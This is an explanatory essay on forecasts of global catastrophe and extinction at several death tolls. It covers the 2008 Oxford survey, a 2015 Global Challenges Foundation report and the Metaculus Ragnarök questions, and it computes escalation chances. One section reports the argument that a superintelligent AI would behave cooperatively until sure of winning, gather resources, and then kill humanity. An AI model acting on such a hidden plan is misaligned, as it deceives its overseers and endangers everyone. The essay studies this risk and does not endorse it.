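# Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction at several death tolls, from the 2008 Oxford survey to the Metaculus Ragnarök series

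## How forecasts at several death tolls give a chance of escalation

Forecasts of global catastrophe estimate the probability that an event such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a failure of advanced artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity by a given date. Many give one probability for one outcome. In a smaller group of exercises, forecasters estimate the same risk at several levels of harm. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, polled participants at an Oxford conference on the chances of a million dead, a billion dead and human extinction before 2100. Since 2018, users of Metaculus, a website that collects and aggregates probability forecasts from the public, have answered a set of linked questions called the Ragnarök series. Subject experts and practised forecasters gave estimates for both catastrophe and extinction in the 2022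 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Readers can use answers like these to estimate how likely a catastrophe, if one occurs, is to kill everyone or nearly everyone.

A single probability can't give a chance of escalation, and for AI, single probabilities are also hard to interpret. People in the field give estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The article lists the p(doom) of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, as 10 to 20 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the same range as his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic,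 has put 10 to 25 percent on a "catastrophic outcome", which may or may not leave survivors.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a more specific estimate, putting the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. That figure doesn't show how likely he thinks smaller disasters are. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance might give the death of at least a tenth of humanity an 11 percent chance, or a 60 percent chance. The first estimate implies that nearly every AI catastrophe that deadly or worse would end in extinction, while the second implies that most would leave survivors.

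### Nested tiers

A severity tier is one of several levels of harm, usually a death toll, at which forecasters rate the same risk. An event that reaches one tier has also reached every lower tier, as an event that kills a billion people has also killed a million. The probability of reaching a tier therefore stays the same or falls as the tiers become more severe.

Sources differ on how many deaths make a "catastrophe". In 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a web page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which hosted the conference, excluded an event with 10,000 deaths and included one with 10 million, but left the threshold between them undefined. The later Ragnarök series and the 2022 tournament use a much higher threshold, the death of at least 10 percent of the human population within five years. "Catastrophe" has that meaning from here on unless a source defines it differently. Astral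 Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says that probably nothing in recorded history would qualify. It estimates that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

Any path to extinction by 2100 must include a catastrophe, a loss of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. About 74 years remain, which is fewer than fifteen five-year periods, and a population that loses less than 10 percent in each of fifteen periods keeps more than 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent, of its people. Over a much longer time, humanity could in principle die out without ever losing a tenth of its number in five years. The Ragnarök series does not depend on this arithmetic, because its creator defined near-extinction so that it always counts as a catastrophe. According to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, the creator's post summarising the results,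 a near-extinction must first meet the 10 percent test and then reduce the population by at least 95 percent within 25 years.

Published forecasts sometimes break the rule. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post from early 2025 on the forum LessWrong, compared prices on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Traders there gave 56 percent to an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people before 2029, and 55 percent to one that kills at least 1,000. The first figure cannot correctly be higher than the second, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders, and those who bet on one did not have to look at the other.

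### The ratio of two tiers

Because extinction lies inside catastrophe, the ordinary rule for conditional probability takes a short form:

P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction and catastrophe) / P(catastrophe) = P(extinction) / P(catastrophe)

The vertical bar means "given". The middle expression simplifies to the last because every extinction is also a catastrophe. The result is the escalation chance, the probability that an event that reaches a lower tier also reaches a specified higher one.

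Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction through AI by the same date. (These numbers, like all unsourced numbers in this section, are invented.) The escalation chance is 2 / 10, or 20 percent. Subtracting 2 from 10 gives an 8 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that humanity survives. If a second forecaster also gives a 2 percent chance of extinction but only a 4 percent chance of catastrophe, the escalation chance is 50 percent. The extinction forecasts alone would not show this difference.

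A chance of escalation means little unless we know the death toll it starts from. If the first forecaster also gives 40 percent to an AI disaster that kills at least a million people, the chance that such a disaster ends in extinction is 2 / 40, or 5 percent, compared with 20 percent for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. These figures are consistent, because one in four disasters that kill a million go on to kill a tenth of humanity and one in five of those end in extinction, which gives one in twenty.

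The division is valid only if both probabilities concern the same cause and the same deadline. Dividing Hubinger's ten-year figure for extinction by somebody's figure for catastrophe by 2100 would not give a chance of escalation. The ratio is also very sensitive to small changes when the probabilities are low. If a forecaster puts catastrophe at 2 percent and hesitates between 0.5 and 1 percent for extinction, the implied chance of escalation is either 25 or 50 percent, and few people can tell half a percent from one percent by introspection.

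### Asking the conditional question directly

Forecasters can also estimate the chance of escalation directly, without the division, by answering whether a catastrophe of this kind, if it happens, will go on to kill nearly everyone. This is a conditional question, which counts only if a stated event happens first. To answer it, a forecaster has to imagine the catastrophe and think about what follows, rather than guess two small numbers on separate occasions. The same person's direct answer may not match the one calculated by division.

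Conditional answers lead back to an ordinary, unconditional probability by multiplication. The Ragnarök questions form a chain of this sort. Their creator, Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, began by asking whether a catastrophe from any cause will occur. A further question asks whether AI would be the cause, if one does. At the end of the AI branch Tamay, in *Ragnarök Question Series*, asked whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95 percent or more. So:

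P(near-extinction through AI) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause | catastrophe) × P(95 percent loss | AI catastrophe)

*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* multiplied the first two probabilities in the chain, using Metaculus figures from early 2025. The median forecast was 33 percent for a catastrophe this century and 40 percent for AI as the cause if one occurred, which gives a 13.2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe (0.33 × 0.40 = 0.132). The third forecast, for escalation to near-extinction, was 50 percent, and multiplying by it gives a 6.6 percent chance of near-extinction through AI. Dividing this unconditional figure by the one for an AI catastrophe recovers the escalation chance (6.6 / 13.2 = 50 percent).

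The product does not show how widely the forecasters disagreed. The same post gives the lower and upper quartiles of the individual forecasts, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of answers. They were 14 and 52 percent on the first question, 15 and 75 percent on the second, and 15 and 87.5 percent on the third. A forecaster at the lower quartile on all three would put the chance of near-extinction through AI at 0.3 percent, and one at the upper quartile on all three would put it at 34 percent, about a hundred times as high.

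### The tiers in numbers of people

The exercises give some death tolls as percentages of humanity and others as head counts. The table converts the tiers using a world population of 8.2 billion, the projection for July 2026 in the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). It assumes that all the deaths in a tier happen at once, and it ignores births.

| Tier | Dead | Share of humanity lost | Survivors |
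|---|---|---|---|
| A million dead | 1 million | 0.012% | 8.199 billion |
| 10 percent loss | 820 million | 10% | 7.38 billion |
| A billion dead | 1 billion | 12.2% | 7.2 billion |
| 95 percent loss | 7.79 billion | 95% | 410 million |
| Fewer than 5,000 left | all but a few thousand | over 99.9999% | under 5,000 |
| Extinction | 8.2 billion | 100% | none |

*The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), from the Japanese agricultural research centre JIRCAS, puts the world population nearer 8.3 billion. This moves the 10 percent threshold to 830 million deaths, which makes no material difference here.

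The rows are very unevenly spaced. The toll grows about 800 times from a million dead to a tenth of humanity, less than tenfold from there to a 95 percent loss, and hardly at all after that, so only the number of survivors separates the remaining tiers. A 95 percent loss today would leave 410 million people, more than now live in the United States. The 2022 tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors is smaller by a factor of 82,000. The tournament counted anything below that threshold as extinction, even if some people were still alive. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* cites a meta-analysis in which the median estimate of the smallest population that lets a species survive in the wild was 4,169, which suggests that a group of under 5,000 survivors would be in serious danger of dying out. A forecaster who keeps to the nesting rule must give escalation to "fewer than 5,000 left" a chance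 no higher than escalation to "95 percent dead".

The 2008 survey's middle tier, a billion dead, can be roughly compared with the later surveys' catastrophe threshold of 10 percent of the population. World population was 6.7 billion in mid-2008, according to PRB's *World Population Highlights* (2008), so a billion deaths meant about 15 percent of humanity when the Oxford participants answered. The later threshold would have been 670 million deaths. The 2008 tier is therefore somewhat more severe but of the same order, though it had no five-year limit. A billion deaths also becomes a smaller share of humanity as the population grows. The U.S. Census Bureau projects 10 billion people by 2060 and a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. A disaster that killed exactly a billion people would pass the 10 percent threshold today but fall a little short of it in the 2090s.

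### Medians of groups and ratios of individuals

Forecasting exercises usually publish the group's median for each question, the answer with half the forecasts above it and half below. It is tempting to divide the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe and to call the result the group's escalation chance. The result can be one that nobody in the group holds. Take three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own escalation chance |
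|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 1% | 50% |

The ratio of the medians is 1 / 10, or 10 percent, but the median of the three individual ratios is 50 percent. They differ because the median for catastrophe comes from B and the median for extinction comes from A, so the division combines two people's answers. With other numbers, the ratio of the medians can be too high instead. Using means doesn't solve the problem. The ratio of the means is about 41 percent and the mean of the ratios is 35 percent, so the same three people's answers give four different escalation chances for the group. Finding out what the typical member thinks requires each person's pair of answers, or a conditional question put to everyone.

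The choice between median and mean still matters for the conditional question, but less. At one point, 226 people had answered Tamay's question on the 95 percent loss, and their answers had a median of 68 percent and a mean of 60 percent.

The ratio is even less reliable when different people answer the two questions. If one group answers both, and each member rates extinction no likelier than catastrophe, the group's medians will keep that order even if their ratio is misleading, but medians from separate groups may not. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* warned that Metaculus forecasts on related questions can be fairly inconsistent for this reason. Chains of forecasts have the same problem, since each link may come from a different set of users. The two Manifold markets are the extreme case, with prices that imply a 102 percent chance that a disaster which kills 1,000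 people will kill 10,000.

### Share and cause

The ratio is the share of catastrophes, weighted by their probability, that end at the higher tier by any route. It doesn't imply that a small disaster grew into a big one, although the word "escalation" suggests this.

By the first forecaster's numbers, 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain an AI catastrophe, and 20 of those 100 end in extinction. Perhaps in 18 of the 20 an AI system kills everyone in a single campaign, and in the other two a disaster kills a tenth of humanity, governments and food supplies fail, and the survivors die out over the following decades. The split could also be two and 18. The chance of escalation is 20 percent either way, but food stores and refuges might prevent most of the extinctions if 18 follow the slower route, and hardly any if only two do. The slower route is a serious possibility for some risks. The Future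 of Humanity Institute noted in 2008 that for many types of destructive event, much of the damage comes from knock-on effects on social order. But forecasts at several death tolls don't show how many of the 20 extinctions would happen this way.

The 20 percent chance of extinction includes futures in which everyone dies at once, because the condition is that "at least 10 percent" of humanity dies. People still alive just after a tenth of humanity had died would know they were not in one of those futures, so their risk would be lower. Suppose that 20 of every 100 futures that meet the condition end in extinction, and 18 of those extinctions are sudden. Two of the remaining 82 futures then end in extinction, so the survivors' risk is about 2.4 percent.

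The ratio can rise while the world gets safer. Suppose better safeguards prevent 40 of the 80 catastrophes that humanity would have survived and none of the 20 extinctions. The escalation chance then rises from 20 percent to 33 percent (20 of the remaining 60), although the risk of extinction has not changed and far fewer people die. Smaller disasters may also make larger ones less likely. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* raises the possibility that an AI disaster of modest size would lead to heavy regulation or closer cooperation between countries, and so prevent something worse. A forecaster who believes this can still give a high escalation chance without contradiction.

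## 2008 to 2015: the first estimates at several levels of harm

The Future of Humanity Institute held the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. In an informal survey, participants, most of them academic experts, gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. They gave estimates for eight risks at each of three levels of harm, from a million dead to extinction, and for the overall risk of extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom published the medians but did not say how many people had answered.

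The lowest tier was modest by the field's standards. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had edited a book on global catastrophic risks that came out the same month. According to Baum's *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009), they set the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, so a billion deaths was far above it.

The table gives all the published medians. The last two columns divide each median by the one for the next lower death toll, and the rows run from the highest to the lowest chance that a catastrophe that kills a billion people also causes extinction. Molecular nanotechnology means manufacturing with atomic precision, which did not exist in 2008.

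| Risk before 2100 | A million dead | A billion dead | Extinction | Million to billion | Billion to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI (total killed) | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons (number killed) | 25% | 10% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 20% | 50% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 33% | 20% |
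| All wars, including civil wars (total killed) | 98% | 30% | 4% | 31% | 13% |
| All nuclear wars (total killed) | 30% | 10% | 1% | 33% | 10% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism (total killed) | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 7% | 3% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 8% | 1% |
| Extinction from any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% | | |

### From a billion deaths to extinction

Whether AI or natural pandemics rank as the greater risk depends on the death toll. Both have a median estimate of 5 percent for a billion deaths, but the pandemic median is six times as high as AI's for a million deaths, and the AI median is a hundred times as high for extinction.

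Going from a million deaths to a billion multiplies the toll by a thousand, while going from a billion to everyone alive in 2008 multiplies it by less than seven. Yet for wars, pandemics and nuclear terrorism, the estimates make the second step less likely than the first. The participants apparently expected some people to survive almost any war or disease because they live in remote places or resist infection. For AI and the two nanotechnology risks, the second step is more likely, as one would expect if the danger came from machines that could find the last survivors.

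The wording of the questions affects how to interpret some of these ratios. The pandemic and accident questions concern the single biggest event, so it makes sense to read their ratios as the chance that such an event would go on to cause extinction. The war questions cover everyone killed in all wars before 2100. Dozens of separate wars over 92 years could kill a billion people in total without any of them coming close to causing extinction, so the 13 percent for wars is not the chance that one enormous war would go on to kill the survivors.

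Some participants made suggestions to policymakers that addressed the second step. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to cause an existential catastrophe. Smaller arsenals would lower the chance that a nuclear war ends in extinction, even if they did not prevent one. Others suggested building refuges, which would have the same effect.

### The equal medians for AI

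The median estimate for superintelligent AI is 5 percent both for a billion deaths and for extinction. Taken at face value, these medians mean that a superintelligent AI that killed a billion people would always go on to kill the rest. For each of the other seven risks, the median for extinction is at most half the median for a billion deaths.

Doubts about whether superintelligent AI will exist by 2100 do not affect an individual's ratio, because they lower both probabilities in the same proportion:

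P(extinction) / P(billion dead) = [P(AI exists) × P(extinction | AI exists)] / [P(AI exists) × P(billion dead | AI exists)]

A participant who answered 5 percent both for a billion deaths and for extinction thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. This holds whatever chance they gave superintelligence of arriving, because that chance cancels out when one answer is divided by the other. If they thought its arrival had a 50 percent chance, they expected extinction in 10 percent of the futures in which it arrived, and if they gave it a 10 percent chance, they expected extinction in half of them.

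These figures are group medians, so they don't show how many participants gave those estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers in an appendix, as grey dots with a bar at the median. The plots show the spread of answers to each question but don't identify who gave each answer, so readers cannot match one person's answers across tiers.

Rounding may also explain part of the equality. A participant who leaned towards 6 percent for a billion deaths and 4 percent for extinction, a ratio of 67 percent, could easily have written 5 percent for both.

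From a million deaths to a billion, however, the median for AI halves from 10 percent to 5 percent, so the participants did not assume that every deadly AI would kill everyone. Going by the medians, an AI disaster that kills at least a million people is as likely to kill fewer than a billion as it is to cause extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report the reasoning behind the answers, but people might shut down a system after it has killed a few million, or further deaths might not serve the system's goals. A system that has killed a billion people despite all resistance has probably already overcome the defences that protected everyone else.

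### Blanks, biases and overlaps

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had excluded blank answers, but acknowledged that some might have meant "zero" rather than "no opinion". Excluding those answers could distort the ratios as well as the medians. In the following invented example, nine people estimate the risks from AI, and three of them leave the extinction question blank because they think extinction is impossible.

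| Answers in percent | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion dead | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| Extinction, without the blanks | | | | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Extinction, with blanks as zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 2 |

Without the blanks, the two medians are equal and the ratio is 100 percent, even though all nine people think extinction is less likely than a billion deaths. With the zeros restored, the ratio drops to 40 percent. The published report doesn't show whether this happened in the Oxford survey. Participants who found superintelligence far-fetched may have left all three tiers blank, which would have raised all three medians but changed the ratio less.

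The respondents were also self-selected, since they had chosen to attend a four-day conference on global catastrophes and then to fill in the form. They probably rated these dangers higher than a random sample of scientists would have. The effect on the escalation chances is harder to judge, because a worried person may give higher figures for both tiers.

Sandberg and Bostrom named two biases. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind, as they would at a conference about disasters. Unpacking bias is the tendency to judge a set of possibilities more likely when they are listed separately than when they are grouped under one heading.

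The table allows a rough check for unpacking bias. If the bias had strongly inflated the estimates for the eight separate risks, their extinction medians should add up to more than the 19 percent for extinction from any cause. They add up to 17.6 percent, which gives no clear sign of the bias. However, a sum of medians is only a crude guide to what individuals thought, and listing the eight risks may have raised the overall estimate too.

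That sum counts some extinctions twice, because "all wars" includes nuclear wars. Dropping the separate 1 percent for nuclear war brings the total to 16.6 percent. Nanotech weapons probably belong under war too, at least partly. If all their victims died in wars, the 4 percent for war would overlap entirely with the 5 percent for nanotech weapons, and the total would be about 12.6 percent. That leaves between 2.4 and 6.4 percentage points for risks not on the survey's list. When asked for more risks, participants named many, including climate-induced disasters, ecological crises, totalitarian world government and asteroid impacts.

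The estimates for these overlapping risks may also be inconsistent. The median probability of extinction is 5 percent for nanotech weapons but 4 percent for all wars. This makes sense only if such weapons could cause extinction outside a war, for example in a terrorist attack. If people used them only in wars, extinction through war would be at least as likely as extinction through nanotech weapons. If the war estimate were 5 percent, the chance that wars killing a billion people would also cause extinction would be 17 percent, rather than the 13 percent in the table.

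### What later writers made of the 19 percent

Later discussions of extinction risk often cited the survey's overall figure. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk*, a forum post from 2018 or later, lists four sources for its author's estimate of about 10 percent, including the 2008 survey, which it calls "casual", and a 2018 Vox article. The article cites the survey and puts the chance of extinction this century at 5 to 19 percent, but the post's author could not tell where the 5 percent came from. A 2016 report that the Future of Humanity Institute helped produce also refers to the survey and says a reasonable estimate is hard to make.

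Only the remaining source, the Stern Review, has a separate origin. This British government report on the economics of climate change used a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction as a modelling assumption, not a forecast. That rate compounds to 9.5 percent over a century. The post rates the strength of all these estimates as "pretty weak", which is reasonable because three of the four trace back to the same group of conference guests, whose number is unknown.

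The survey's result was not unusual among people who study the subject. In *Existential Risk* (2013), Bostrom described estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century as fairly typical. That total includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so the survey's 19 percent for extinction alone is towards the high end. Agreement within a small field is also weaker evidence when its members know one another's estimates.

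Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) defended rough figures on more practical grounds in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm. They suspected that extreme risks attracted so little interest partly because nobody had put numbers on them, so they collected the best estimates they could find, hoping others would improve them. They call the results "placeholder estimates" in the executive summary.

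### Infinite threshold and infinite impact

Pamlin and Armstrong gave most of their twelve risks two probabilities, one for an "infinite threshold" and one for an "infinite impact". An infinite impact is either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering from which it never recovers. The infinite threshold is the level of harm that can set off a chain of events leading first to a collapse and later to an infinite impact. They used "collapse" to mean a drastic, lasting, worldwide fall in population and in political, economic and social complexity.

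Experts whom Pamlin and Armstrong consulted suggested a tentative threshold of two billion people dying relatively quickly. That was about 28 percent of the 2013 world population of about 7.2 billion, and a higher bar than the one billion deaths used in the 2008 survey. Pamlin and Armstrong did not use this threshold consistently. They refer to two billion people "negatively affected" when they explain why they left some risks off their list, and to two billion suffering in the chapter on ecological catastrophe. Either is much easier to reach than two billion deaths.

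Unlike the 2008 survey, their report describes what would have to happen between the two levels. A disaster would first have to overcome the resilience of societies and ecosystems and bring civilisation down. The survivors would then have to fail to rebuild. They might lose the skills that keep technology going, be hit by a second disaster while weak, or find a new industrial revolution too hard without easily reached coal and oil. Food stores, tool stores and trained crews could help them rebuild.

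The estimates cover the next 100 years, except those for climate change, which cover 200 years. The last column of the table shows the second probability divided by the first.

| Risk | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Chance of going from one to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
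| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | 100% on their reasoning |

On these figures, a nuclear war that crosses the threshold has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to an infinite impact, and a pandemic has a one in 50,000 chance. Pamlin and Armstrong explain the low figure for pandemics by noting that disease leaves infrastructure and ecosystems intact, so the survivors would have more to work with. The outcome of a nuclear war would depend on whether smoke from burning cities caused a nuclear winter, and how severe it was. That depends partly on the season and the weather at the time. Pamlin and Armstrong list their sources for the nuclear estimates, including work on nuclear winter and famine, but do not show how they derived 0.005 percent from them.

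The 2015 chances are far below those of 2008. By the Oxford medians, a nuclear war that killed a billion people had a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, 100 times the 2015 figure. For a natural pandemic the chance was 1 percent, 500 times the 2015 figure. The difference in definitions should have made the 2015 chances higher, because they start from a higher death toll and count permanent collapse as well as extinction. Either the conference participants greatly overrated the danger to the last survivors or Pamlin and Armstrong greatly underrated it, and nobody has data on what follows the death of two billion people to show which.

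### Why AI got the same range twice

Nine of the twelve risks have a figure at both levels. For eight of them, the chance of going from the threshold to an infinite impact is 2 percent or less. The exception is AI, which has the same range at both levels. Pamlin and Armstrong state that for AI there is no difference between the two levels, and that the risk is almost "all or nothing". The identical ranges alone would not prove this, since 8 percent for the threshold and 2 percent for an infinite impact would fit inside them.

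They argue that an extremely intelligent AI would turn on humans only if it expected to win, and would remain a working part of society until then. If it could bring about the collapse of civilisation, they reason, it could certainly kill the people who were left. They add that such an AI would tend to gather resources whatever its goals, and would build a world without humans unless its goals spelled out human survival and human values in full. They conclude that extinction is more likely than a lesser disaster. In the 2008 medians, by contrast, extinction through AI was only as likely as an AI disaster that killed at least a million people and left survivors.

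The argument applies to one kind of AI, and Pamlin and Armstrong describe others in the same chapter. If extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, the world may contain many AI systems of different abilities, with none dominant. They expect this to bring economic disruption and possibly wars fought with AI, which, like other wars, could kill two billion people and leave survivors. They also say that humans might contain an attack by AIs of limited intelligence, or by AIs forced to strike before they were ready. Each of these possibilities raises the chance of crossing the threshold more than it raises the chance of an infinite impact, so the first probability should be somewhat higher than the second. Elsewhere in the report they say that none of the twelve risks is likely to lead directly to an infinite impact, which is hard to reconcile with an AI that plans to leave nobody alive.

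They wrote that AI was the risk about which people knew least, and that the only existing estimates came from a small group that included many people "with a passion for AI". An endnote gives two sources for the range of 0 to 10 percent: a 2013 blog post that collected opinions on unfriendly AI, and the 2008 Oxford survey. The equal figures of 2015 therefore do not independently support the equal medians of 2008.

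Pamlin and Armstrong also cited the Oxford survey as a source for nanotechnology, but they did not simply copy its pattern. The survey's medians imply a 50 percent chance that a nanotechnology disaster that kills a billion people also causes extinction, while their own figures imply 1.25 percent. For AI, they gave the two levels of harm the same probability because they had an argument for doing so, and the case for treating AI differently depends much more on that argument than on the Oxford numbers.

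## 2018 to 2021: the Metaculus Ragnarök questions and their first results

In October 2018 Tamay Besiroglu, who posts on Metaculus under his first name, began a series of questions there that asked directly how likely a catastrophe was to end in extinction. He named the series after Ragnarök, the destruction of the world in Norse myth. Neither the Oxford survey nor Pamlin and Armstrong's report had asked anyone that question, so readers had to divide one estimate by another to get an answer. Metaculus users could revise their answers later, so the series produced a running estimate.

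### From any catastrophe to a 95 percent loss

Tamay opened the first question in the chain on 11 October 2018. It resolves as "yes" if a catastrophe happens before 2100, and any people living off Earth count as part of the population. In the background text, Tamay listed possible causes and some general arguments about how long humanity is likely to last, such as the Doomsday argument, which uses the number of people born so far to estimate how many are still to be born.

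The next set of questions is about the cause of a catastrophe. Two days after opening the series, Tamay asked whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". On the same day Tamay asked about climate change and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale interference with the climate), and about nanotechnology. Nuclear war and biotechnology each had a question too. All of these questions are void if no catastrophe happens by 2100.

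A catastrophe counts as an AI catastrophe if it results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". This leaves much to the judges' discretion. If terrorists use an AI system to design a virus that kills a billion people, a forecaster has to guess whether the judges will blame the AI or the biotechnology. The rule also differs from the title. An army whose AI weapons work exactly as intended and kill a tenth of humanity seems to satisfy the rule about deployment, but few people would call that a failure of AI. Such a war would probably leave survivors, so forecasters who include wars of this kind should give AI a higher chance of being the cause and a lower chance of going on to kill 95 percent of humanity.

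The last question in each branch is about near-extinction. Tamay opened the one for AI on 13 January 2019, three months after the rest of the chain.

A near-extinction must by definition also count as a catastrophe, but this 10 percent condition is redundant. A population that shrinks to a twentieth of its size in 25 years loses about 11 percent a year on average, and at least 45 percent in at least one five-year period within that time. Near-extinction in this series is therefore always fast, and a disaster that wrecks civilisation and leaves the survivors to dwindle over a century counts only as a catastrophe, even if the last of them eventually dies. Pamlin and Armstrong's "infinite impact" included such slow endings, provided civilisation never recovered.

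The AI question's planned resolution date of June 2101 may also be too early, since the 25 years after an AI catastrophe in 2090 would not end until 2115. Tamay added a near-extinction question for "other risks" on 29 December 2021 with a resolution date at the end of 2124, which leaves enough time. The AI question's earlier date probably had little effect on its forecasts, because it matters only for catastrophes after about 2076 and administrators can change it.

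### The table of February 2021

Besiroglu (2019) published *Ragnarök series*, an update on the results, on Metaculus on 15 October 2019, a year after the series began. The community forecast a 9.2 percent chance of near-extinction from all causes, of which AI accounted for 7.3 percentage points. In September 2020, a forecaster still using the series cited a 9.7 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and a 7.5 percent chance of near-extinction through AI, which implies a 77 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would escalate to near-extinction.

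The series' most cited results come from *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post Tamay published on 10 February 2021, when the series had collected nearly 2,000 predictions. The table below gives the figures from the post's original version. All are Metaculus Predictions, which weight forecasters by their track records. The last column divides the near-extinction figure by the catastrophe figure.

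| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near-extinction by 2100 | Escalation chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4.18% | 0.29% | 7% |
| Biotechnology or engineered pathogens | 4.18% | 0.17% | 4% |
| AI failure | 3.99% | 1.88% | 47% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 1.71% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology failure | 0.57% | not given | |

Nuclear war, biotechnology and AI are about equally likely to cause a catastrophe, but AI is more than six times as likely as nuclear war and eleven times as likely as biotechnology to cause a near-extinction. AI accounts for 27 percent of the summed probability of catastrophe and 80 percent of that of near-extinction. For nuclear war, biotechnology and climate taken together, the chance that a catastrophe becomes a near-extinction is just under 5 percent.

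The division is better justified here than in the 2008 survey because the Ragnarök forecasters answered the conditional question itself. The 47 percent should be their answer to it, recovered by reversing a multiplication. The climate figure is the least precise because 0.02 percent could have been anything from 0.015 to 0.025 percent before rounding. The chance of escalation is therefore low, between 0.9 and 1.5 percent.

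AI also stood out in 2008, but the Metaculus chances are lower than the Oxford ones for every risk that the two exercises share. The Oxford chances were 100 percent for AI, 20 percent for an engineered pandemic and 10 percent for nuclear war. The Metaculus chances should have been higher, because a 95 percent loss is easier to reach than extinction. The Metaculus catastrophe threshold is also slightly easier to reach, which should have lowered the chances, but the difference is too small to explain the drop from 100 to 47 percent for AI.

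The two sets of figures are also not independent, because forecasters could read the Oxford medians in the background text of the question on biological near-extinction. There Tamay quoted 0.05 percent for extinction through a natural pandemic and 2 percent through an engineered one. The same text gave an annual probability of 0.0000014 for an attack that kills more than five billion people, extrapolated from historical data, which comes to about 0.011 percent over the eight decades to 2100. The forecasters' 0.17 percent for near-extinction is twelve times lower than the Oxford figure for engineered pandemics and fifteen times higher than the extrapolation, even though a 95 percent loss means well over five billion deaths. Accidents could account for some of the difference from the extrapolation, which covers only attacks. Perhaps the forecasters also chose a number between the two they were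 shown.

The forum post now shows different numbers, because Tamay replaced the table in June 2022 and again in September 2023. The current version of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* describes the June 2022 figures as the estimates from when he first posted it, but he had posted it 16 months earlier. Some of the old commentary also remains, including a sentence that names nuclear war and engineered pathogens as the likeliest causes of a catastrophe, although the table above it gives AI a much higher probability than either. The 2021 figures survive in the transcript of an audio version. The 3.99 percent for an AI catastrophe also appears in a table that compares the 2022 tournament's forecasts with earlier ones.

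### Two aggregates of the same forecasts

People who visited the question pages in early 2021 saw higher numbers than those in the post, because Metaculus publicly displayed only the Community Prediction. To see the Metaculus Prediction on an open question, users had to reach a certain level on the site and then spend tachyons, its virtual currency. Most readers of the post therefore could not check the table.

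A spreadsheet of forecasts on existential risk preserves the Community Predictions for all three links of the AI chain: 24 percent for a catastrophe, 22 percent for AI as the cause and 51 percent for a 95 percent loss. It has no date of its own, but it was probably the list of search results that a reader named William Kiely posted under Tamay's table on 24 February 2021. The 24 percent also matches what another commenter, Benjamin Todd, saw on the site on 4 May that year. Multiplying along the chain gives:

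P(AI catastrophe) = 0.24 × 0.22 = 5.3%

P(near-extinction through AI) = 0.24 × 0.22 × 0.51 = 2.7%

| Aggregate, February 2021 | AI catastrophe | Near-extinction through AI | Escalation chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 5.3% | 2.7% | 51% |
| Metaculus Prediction | 3.99% | 1.88% | 47% |

The weighted aggregate is about a quarter lower for catastrophe and about 30 percent lower for near-extinction. The two forecasts differ mostly in the probability of a catastrophe, and give nearly the same probability that a catastrophe would escalate to near-extinction.

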